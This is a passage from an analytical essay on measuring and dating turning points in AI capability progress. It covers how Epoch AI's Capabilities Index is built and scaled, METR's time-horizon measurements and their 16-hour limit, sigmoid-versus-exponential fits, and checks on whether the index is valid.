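Two shared models are too few to link benchmarks reliably, however. If Q had scored 97.0% on the easy benchmark instead of 98.2%, the same steps would give R a capability of 3.0. That half-unit error equals nearly a year of progress at the frontier, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.55 units a year. Small errors in Q's score matter this much because Q is close to the ceiling of the easy benchmark, where large differences in capability produce tiny differences in score. A reliable link needs many shared models, preferably with middling scores on both benchmarks.

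Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Joining benchmarks also doesn't remove the need for new ones, because the method can no longer tell the leading models apart once they score near 100% on every benchmark in the collection.

### Fitting the model to 1,324 scores

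Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's collection. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest come from outside sources, where the set-up can vary from model to model. To ensure enough overlap between benchmarks, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer. Their main analysis starts in 2023 because few earlier models have enough scores.

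A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise

Σ [observed score − σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))]² + penalty

The sum is ordinary least squares. The penalty, known as regularisation, has a strength of 0.1 and grows with the square of the estimates, which keeps them from becoming extreme. If every model scored zero on some benchmark, for example, any very high difficulty would fit the scores almost perfectly, and the penalty keeps the estimate moderate.

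The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit of capability then multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by e, or about 2.7, which would raise a score of 50% to 73%. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, or roughly one for every five scores.

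The equation does not include release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in the estimated capabilities over time is not built into the method. This is important for dating a change in the rate of progress.

The method also needs no explicit weights like those in the Conference Board's indices, but it weights benchmarks implicitly. Each score counts once, so benchmarks with scores for more models have more influence. Ho and colleagues point out that cutting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. They also think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

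### From capability units to ECI points

For the public index, Epoch AI replaces the WinoGrande scale with one based on two well-known models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its version of June 2024, has a score of 130, and GPT-5 has 150. In the estimates of Ho and colleagues these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points, and one unit is about 24 points:

ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C_m − 1.81)

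GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, comes out at 125, close to the 126.2 Epoch AI gave it in September 2026. The two differ partly because the index has changed. The figure of 2.65 is for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, but Epoch AI gave exactly 150 to the medium setting and 149.6 to the high one in an early edition of the index. According to Aigazine, the index switched in 2026 to a single score per model, based on the model's best result across settings.

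The statistical method has changed too, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a combination of item response theory and Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each score as well as a best estimate. The index drew on 39 benchmarks in the early edition and 41 by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, though an unsigned summary from August, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, gives more than 50. Adding a benchmark can slightly change the scores of older models, because the method estimates all the scores together.

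### What a point means

On a benchmark with the same slope as WinoGrande, a gain of one ECI point raises a score of 50% to about 51%. The same gain raises the score more on a steeper benchmark, and almost not at all on one where the model gets nearly every question right or nearly every question wrong.

In Epoch AI's data for the early edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5, which was 20 ECI points higher, solved 87%. On the much harder FrontierMath, the same 20-point difference raised the score only from 1% to 25%. GPT-4, with an ECI of about 126, had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so further ECI gains could raise the score there only slightly.

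Ho and colleagues suggest two other ways to read the scale. The first is to compare progress with familiar steps, such as the gap of about 25 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with o1-mini roughly halfway between them. The second is to convert capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. By their formula, the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points, although they call this kind of conversion fairly speculative.

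The spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, so a point does not measure a fixed quantity of intelligence. The scale also has no true zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. If Epoch AI had chosen 100 and 200 for its two anchor models, the same gap would look like a doubling. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI with IQ, where the spacing also depends on a statistical model's assumptions and the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

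A joined series may not match people's impressions of progress. When Ho and colleagues added older models to their data, their estimates put GPT-5 about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, and GPT-4 only about 0.6 above GPT-3, yet many people had found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. They offer two possible reasons. Many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may have made the later step feel smaller, and the estimates for the oldest models rest on little data.

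Models with the same score can also have different strengths. In the early edition, o3-mini at its medium setting and Claude Opus 4.1 in its basic setting both had an ECI of 138.6, but o3-mini solved 64% of OTIS Mock AIME and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 40%. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate versions of the index for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. These versions keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from its results in that field alone.

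### Rules for building a frontier series

A list of model scores is not yet a time series. The usual next step is to keep only the records. The data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 give these records, starting with GPT-4:

| Release date | Model | ECI | Days as record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 34 |
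| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
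| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |

Claude Fable 5 has the top score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval includes the scores of the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, and of Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored 161.6.

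Keeping only records leaves out small and cheap models, which companies release for reasons other than pushing the frontier. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, which scored 141.1, on the same day as GPT-5. A trend through every named release would depend on how many such models companies chose to launch. However, keeping only records favours models whose scores are overestimated. Such a model is more likely to set a record, and later models that may be better can then fail to beat its score. A version of GPT-4 Turbo dated January 2024 missed the record by 0.2 points. If the estimate for GPT-4 were slightly lower, that version would have set a record, and the longest gap in the table would shrink from 352 days to 317.

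Which models set records also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI fits separate trends to reasoning models and other models, and counts records within each group. This gives 23 records, five of which would not be records on a single frontier because a reasoning model had already scored higher.

An analyst can fit a trend to the records, with one point for each, or first turn them into a daily series. The simplest daily series repeats the current record until a new one replaces it. This gives GPT-4's score 352 entries and Gemini 2.5 Pro's only 16, although each score is a single estimate. A statistical test that treated those entries as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. Epoch AI instead draws a straight line between records. On 1 March 2025, the repeated record is 142.7, the score of o1, while the straight line is at 144.1 because it is rising toward Gemini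 2.5 Pro's score. Interpolation is reasonable for studying the past, but nobody could have computed that value on 1 March, because the next record came out 30 days later. Testing an early-warning rule on interpolated data therefore gives the rule information that was not available at the time.

Anyone building a long series must also choose which date to give each model. Epoch AI uses release dates, which are public but not always clear. Its table gives 25 January 2024 for a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023. The date on which a company finished a model would be closer to the research. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, and releases it six months later. If the company then cuts this delay to two months, the next model will come out two months after its predecessor. The series by release date will gain 7 points in those two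 months, a rate of 42 a year, while the series by completion date continues at 14 a year. But outsiders rarely know completion dates, and a company that publishes them needs a firm rule for when a model counts as finished.

What a bend in the series can mean depends on whether the series covers one company or the whole industry. Of the 13 records from o1-mini onwards, OpenAI set ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one, so for most of that period the industry frontier largely reflected OpenAI's progress. An industry series can also bend when no company has changed pace. If one company starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year, and another starts at 80 and gains 20, the second takes the lead after two years. The slope of the frontier then doubles, although both companies have improved steadily. Separate series for each company would show this, but each would have fewer points.

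Finally, the series can include models that a company uses internally but has not released, as Anthropic's AECI does. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page of notes, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

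Internal models add data points and show progress before the public sees it, but the series is consistent only if it includes them throughout or not at all. If they run six months ahead of released models on a frontier that rises by 14 points a year, adding them halfway through lifts the series by 7 points at once, which looks like a level shift in capability but reflects only the change in coverage.

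## Does the answer depend on which series and which scale is used?

The main alternative to the ECI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The two series rank models in much the same order, but ECI scores rise in a roughly straight line with a bend in it, while horizons in minutes curve steeply upwards. Whether progress appears to have sped up can therefore depend on the scale chosen.

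### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, and one of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

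Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

- p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t.
- h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which p is one half.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a 50% horizon h of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.8 would complete about 75% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 11 minutes.

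The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. METR measures task length by timing people, whereas the ECI derives difficulty from the models' own scores. The horizon is therefore a length of time, which a layperson can understand.

Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at 110 minutes. Over the whole period from 2019, the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace.

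A model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it can work unattended for two hours.

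### The 16-hour limit

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that already had horizons, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. The new set has no task longer than 30 hours and very few close to that length.

The leading models reached the end of this range within months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom. That gap is about 2.7 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the long-run pace. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When METR added the model on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements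 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Even below 16 hours, estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on the method. METR (2026), in a study of its own modelling choices, tested how far the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would move from its central value of 11 hours 59 minutes:

- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change was 5 to 10%.
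- Correcting for errors in the task lengths cut it by roughly 25 to 40%, though with great uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and the longest tasks are probably overestimates.
- Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success cut it to 9 hours.

In the last result, better performance gives a shorter horizon, which looks absurd. This happens because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. With so few long tasks to constrain the other end, a flatter curve crosses 50% later.

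Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. This argument is weaker at the edge of the range. Leaving out the public tasks shortened Opus 4.6's horizon much more than its predecessors' horizons, which changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

When METR fits trends, it leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows the same rule. This keeps bad estimates out of the trend, but it also removes the models that would show an acceleration first. If some frontier models stay below the limit while better ones exceed it, the remaining points will show a slowdown that did not happen. In practice, the series has stopped. METR's page lists several major models without a horizon, including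 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and as of October 2026 its chart still ended with Mythos Preview.

### How a change of scale creates an acceleration

Ho and colleagues convert capability C, in their original units, to a horizon in minutes by the formula

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The series below all describe the same models, assuming the frontier starts at GPT-5's 2.65 and gains a steady 0.55 units a year. The benchmark in the third column is invented, with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 2.

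| Year | Capability C | Benchmark score | Horizon (minutes) | Doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 50% | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 75% | 1,380 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 90% | 10,500 | 5.9 |

Capability rises in a straight line. The benchmark gains 25 points in the first year and 15 in the second, so it shows a slowdown. The horizon gains 1,200 minutes in the first year and 9,100 in the second, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The horizon also rises in a straight line when counted in doublings.

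Calculus gives the general rule. If a new scale is some function f of capability, its acceleration is

f′(C) × C″ + f″(C) × (C′)²

where C′ is the rate of progress in capability and C″ is its acceleration. The first term is the original acceleration, stretched or shrunk. The second depends on how the new scale bends and on how fast capability is rising, so it can be large when C″ is zero.

A change of scale can also remove an acceleration. Suppose the horizon in successive years is 1, 2, 8 and 128 hours. Counted in doublings since the first year, that is 0, 1, 3 and 7, which still accelerates. If x is the number of doublings, log₂(1 + x) gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line. Any series that keeps rising can be straightened by some rescaling, so an analyst who chooses the scale after seeing the data can always make the acceleration disappear.

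### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Critics of both measures argue that general capability has no right scale. If so, analysts cannot dismiss the steep curve in minutes on the grounds that C is the right scale. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but to say that progress has sped up, an analyst must also know that a later improvement was larger, relative to the time it took, than an earlier one. That requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, as degrees do for temperature.

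The ECI doesn't have such a scale, because its spacing comes from its statistical model. Minutes of human time have a true zero and an agreed length, but they measure how long tasks are, and ability doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes in February 2026. If capability were proportional to minutes, those six months would have brought four times as much progress as the whole history of AI up to GPT-5, which few people who used both models would believe.

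One explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A slightly harder problem can take a person several times as long, so a steady rise in AI ability would produce an exponential rise in time horizon. The exponential shape would then come more from how human time depends on difficulty than from how AI improves.

The tests also change along the scale. METR combines single-step tasks lasting seconds with much longer projects, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where the two groups meet. Long tasks can separate models more sharply simply because they have more steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate rises by 3 points on one-step tasks, but from 36% to 67% on tasks that require it to get 20 steps right. Benchmark designers also try to set difficulties that will distinguish current models.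 Both series could therefore bend at the same time because researchers began to use a different kind of test.

Success on tests also differs from capability. Even a perfect scale for the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly would not show how much better one model is at mathematics than another.

### Possible replies

One reply is to use the logarithm of the horizon. Doublings are a natural unit for a quantity that ranges from seconds to days. METR also reports that an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in minutes.

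But equal steps in the log horizon do not represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data the shape of the curve relating difficulty for AI to human completion time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

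In the same study, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the study's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability, slightly mislabeled as a measure of time horizons. This supports using the log horizon as a reference series, but it also makes the log horizon's agreement with the ECI weaker evidence than it seems, because both are estimates of ability from a logistic curve.

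Another reply is to anchor capability to an outside quantity that matters in its own right, as METR does with human time. But several anchors are available, and they disagree. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A constant ratio would be harmless, because it would shift every log horizon by the same amount. But if contractors took 5 times as long on short tasks and 18 times as long on long ones, a tenfold rise in contractor time would be less than a threefold rise in maintainer time. The choice of tasks also matters. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with lengths estimated by engineers. Those engineers may have underestimated how long the easier repairs take an outsider.

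Human time hardly works as an anchor in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Money would be a more meaningful anchor for economic questions, but prices and revenues also reflect competition, habits and how quickly firms adopt new tools.

The most defensible answer is to claim only what would hold under any reasonable change of scale. Allowing only smooth changes works better than allowing every change that keeps the models in order, because no acceleration would hold under all of those. When the rate of progress in capability changes suddenly, a smooth rescaling multiplies the rates just before and after the change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

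For example, suppose capability gains 0.3 units in the year before a break and 0.6 in the year after. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a horizon of 20 minutes grows to 61 minutes in the first year and 554 in the second. The yearly gain rises 12-fold, from about 41 minutes to 493. At the break, however, the horizon's growth rate doubles from 67 to 134 minutes a year, just as capability's growth rate doubles. Without any break, the yearly gain in minutes would still have tripled.

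A sudden break is therefore a more robust finding than a gradual acceleration, and its date is more robust than its size. But models come out weeks or months apart, so an analyst has to average the rate over a period in which the scale may bend. A scale can also bend sharply, as METR's may do where the short tasks meet the long ones.

Comparing the dates when two companies reach the same level avoids much of the problem of choosing a scale. If one company reaches a certain level a year after its rival and a higher level only six months after, it is catching up on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. But the rival could have slowed down, so a shrinking gap doesn't show that the frontier has sped up.

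### The sigmoid hypothesis

The choice of scale also affects predictions of a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling, to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

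They also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that a model gets from its size, data and ordinary training, and "reasoning" is the extra ability of reasoning models. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for non-reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes. In this account, reasoning ability rose rapidly as base ability levelled out, and the two together looked like one exponential. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The horizon then levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

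Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, using the same models that they had used to fit them:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The sigmoids have the lowest errors, but the comparison is not a fair test, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the single sigmoid to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon and the two-component models are meant to predict success on individual tasks. This difference matters a great deal. The two-component exponential in the last row has eight times the error of METR's curve, even though it becomes that curve when its reasoning term is close to zero and so could have done at least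 as well.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-2's 2-second horizon by half adds almost nothing. On a log scale, the GPT-2 miss is larger. Whether a sigmoid has an inflection point also depends on the scale. Its logarithm has none, because the sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls from the start and has already halved by the time growth in minutes peaks.

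Later models had time horizons well above the single sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection and had a horizon of about 137 minutes. The curve is typically off by only about 5 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must be below about five hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, and the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, which leaves out the public tasks and corrects for noise, is still slightly over five hours. For Mythos Preview, even the bottom of the confidence interval is 8.5 hours.

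The two-component model also predicted too low a horizon for early 2026. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives only about four hours by February, compared with almost twelve for Opus 4.6. The model's main prediction, a plateau after July, is still untested on this series because METR's chart ends in May. A sigmoid with a later inflection could also fit the new points. METR rejects logistic trends because, before growth has visibly slowed, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. Ge and colleagues showed that a good exponential fit to past data can't rule out a plateau, but their own predicted dates for one have held up poorly so far.

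### Comparing the candidates

Another kind of series uses head-to-head ratings. People vote for the better of two models' answers, and a formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. These ratings have a clear unit, but they measure what voters prefer. If voters can't judge the hardest answers, a large improvement may barely change the ratings.

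| Series | Span | Breadth | Unit | Ceiling | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Well covered from 2023 | Dozens of benchmarks, leaning towards mathematics and reasoning | Points spaced by an assumed S-curve | None while harder benchmarks keep arriving | Needs results on several benchmarks |
| Log time horizon | 2019 to May 2026 | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Doublings of human task time | About 16 hours | At least one to two weeks of testing; METR skips some models |
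| Single benchmark | Often only one or two years | One skill or subject | Share of tasks solved | 100%, or less if the answer key has errors | Often available at release |
| Head-to-head ratings | From 2023 | Whatever voters ask | Odds of winning a vote | Voters' ability to tell answers apart | Needs enough votes |

The ECI is the best reference series for now, mainly because it covers many skills and can still measure improvement in the best models. The log horizon is easier to interpret and goes back further, so it is a useful check on any break before spring 2026. It can't confirm a later break until METR has enough tasks that take people several days.

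## How is a proposed reference series validated?

The ECI is a good reference series only if its scores track capability, and nobody can check that directly because no AI model's capability is known in advance. A thermometer maker, by contrast, can test a new instrument in melting ice, whose temperature is known. The OECD could check whether industrial production had moved with GDP once official GDP figures came out, but AI has no slower, more trusted measure to check the ECI against.

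Analysts have to rely on indirect checks, each of which tests a single property, so an index can pass some and fail others. Passing one may be little evidence that the index dates turning points correctly. For example, an index could rank every model correctly and still put a turning point at the wrong date, because the date depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

### Does the index predict an outside measure?

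An index that captured only skill at its own tests would be a poor guide to how models do on other tasks. Ho and colleagues checked for this using METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using a random sample of about 60% of the models in METR's data, and then used the line to predict the horizons of the rest.

The result was an R² of 0.85. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value means worse predictions than that. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, gave an R² of only 0.75 when converted to log odds. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models that were also in METR's data, too few to test. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62, and two of them, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, had negative R² values.

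Six benchmarks beat the combined score, but none of them shared more than 13 models with METR. FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 comes from about ten models, with the line fitted to about six and tested on about four. The combined score had roughly twice as many models as the largest of these six, but that left only about ten for the test, so a different random split could easily change its R² of 0.85.

A more serious problem is that newer models have both higher scores and longer horizons, and any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated. Epoch AI gives this warning about METR's data in a study of correlations between benchmarks. The data run from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. The index should therefore have to predict horizons better than release dates do.

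In the tables that Epoch AI published with data to December 2025, 26 models have both an ECI score and a time horizon. Straight lines fitted to the logarithms of those horizons give these values of R²:

| Predictor | All 26 models | The 16 released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Release date | 0.68 | 0.38 |

These lines were fitted without holding out any models, so they overstate the accuracy of both predictors. Release date alone still does about as well as a typical benchmark did in the test by Ho and colleagues. The ECI does clearly better than release date, even among models from a single year, so it contains information about capability that release date does not.

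It still makes large errors on individual models. In the same tables, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro score between 146 and 147, but their horizons are 91, 122 and 39 minutes respectively.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, so repeating this check on the current index would first require refitting it without them. A separate test, more relevant for dating, is whether the two series also bend at the same time.

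### Is one number enough?

In the ECI's equation, every benchmark's curve rises with capability, so a more capable model should score higher on every benchmark. Residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, show how well this holds. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They fitted the equation to these same scores, which makes this an easy test.

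The model's prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, the model predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* studies this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and its largest weights are all positive, so it looks like general capability. The second gives positive weight to office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weight to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It is called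 "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

This second component is only slightly larger than the largest that would appear in random data of the same shape, so one number is a fair approximation for models alone. It is a poor one when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models do the opposite. No single number can produce both orderings, so that project uses four.

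### How a change in training could look like a turning point

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives results on every test, so developers can only raise all the scores together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers invest in improving each one. The two worlds produce similar benchmark data, but Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

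The difference matters for dating turning points. Suppose the world is contingent and an index gives 70% of its weight to mathematics and 30% to office tasks. Developers can add a total of 20 points a year across the two. While they split their effort equally, each ability gains 10 points a year, and so does the index. Then they shift towards mathematics, which gains 16 points a year while office tasks gain 4. The index now rises by 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 4 = 12.4 points a year, a lasting acceleration of 24%, although total progress has not changed. With the weights reversed, the same shift would look like a slowdown to 7.6 points a year.

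An analyst could guard against this by estimating separate series for mathematics, coding and other fields and checking whether they all change slope at the same time. Epoch AI's domain-specific indices don't work for this check because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a one-off jump in a field but not a difference in long-run rates.

### Does the result depend on the basket?

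If a turning point moves or disappears when one benchmark is left out, it probably reflects that benchmark more than AI progress in general. Ho and colleagues tried a milder test, varying the minimum number of benchmarks per model, and found very similar results. When Epoch AI added older models with sparse data to its December 2025 analysis, the largest change in rank was from 97th to 102nd. Both results suggest that the ranking is stable, but a turning point can move even when no model changes rank.

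The basket also changes quickly. It grew from 41 benchmarks in June 2026 to 59 in the current list, and some of the additions test very different skills, such as finding exploits in software and training other models.

In the original method, a benchmark published as two similar halves counts twice. Suppose one benchmark implies a capability of 140 for a model and an equally informative one implies 146. The estimate is about 143, but it rises to about 144 if the second benchmark's owner publishes it as two halves.

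Epoch AI's current list contains several related pairs, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath. Each pair differs in difficulty, so they aren't pure duplicates, but they probably give their subjects extra weight. The newer Bayesian version of the index estimates how noisy each benchmark is, which should help if smaller halves give noisier scores, but won't if both halves are biased towards the same models for the same reason. The proper remedy is to fit the statistical model to individual questions wherever those results are available, as Ho and colleagues suggest for future work.

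**Errors in the answer key.** Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the original version of FrontierMath's easier tiers. It now rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable mark counts as 100%. A raw score of 2% becomes 3.5%, and a raw score of 50% becomes 88%. The gap between models with those two scores widens from 3.9 to 5.3 in log odds. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, whose slope Epoch AI puts at 0.21, the extra 1.4 equals nearly 7 ECI points. Dozens of other benchmarks dilute the effect, but the correction always moves the leading models further ahead of the rest. Uncorrected errors therefore make recent progress look slower than it was.

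**Test set-ups and computation.** Scores also depend on the prompt, the software around the model, and how much computation the model may use while answering. In the early edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of it. That 4.4-point difference equals almost four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. If testers steadily raise these token limits, part of the index's rise comes from using more computation per answer.

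Whether that is a flaw depends on what the series is for. Someone worried about what AI could do at any price wants the highest allowance, while someone studying research progress might want a constant one. The current index also takes a model's best result on each benchmark, which creates a small bias because a model tested at four settings has four chances of a lucky result. If newer models come with more settings, their scores will be slightly too high compared with older models' scores. Epoch AI lists building the tools to compare models under the same conditions as one of the next steps for this work.

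### Do revisions change the slope?

A series that passes every check above can still be a poor basis for dating turning points if its past values keep changing. The ECI's past values do change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that new results can shift a model's score even when that model's own data stay the same.

The table below compares three vintages of the index to show how much this matters. The earliest runs to September 2025 and has separate scores for each reasoning setting, so the table uses the high setting where there is one. The second comes from the December 2025 analysis, and the third from the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

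| | Early edition | December 2025 | September 2026 |
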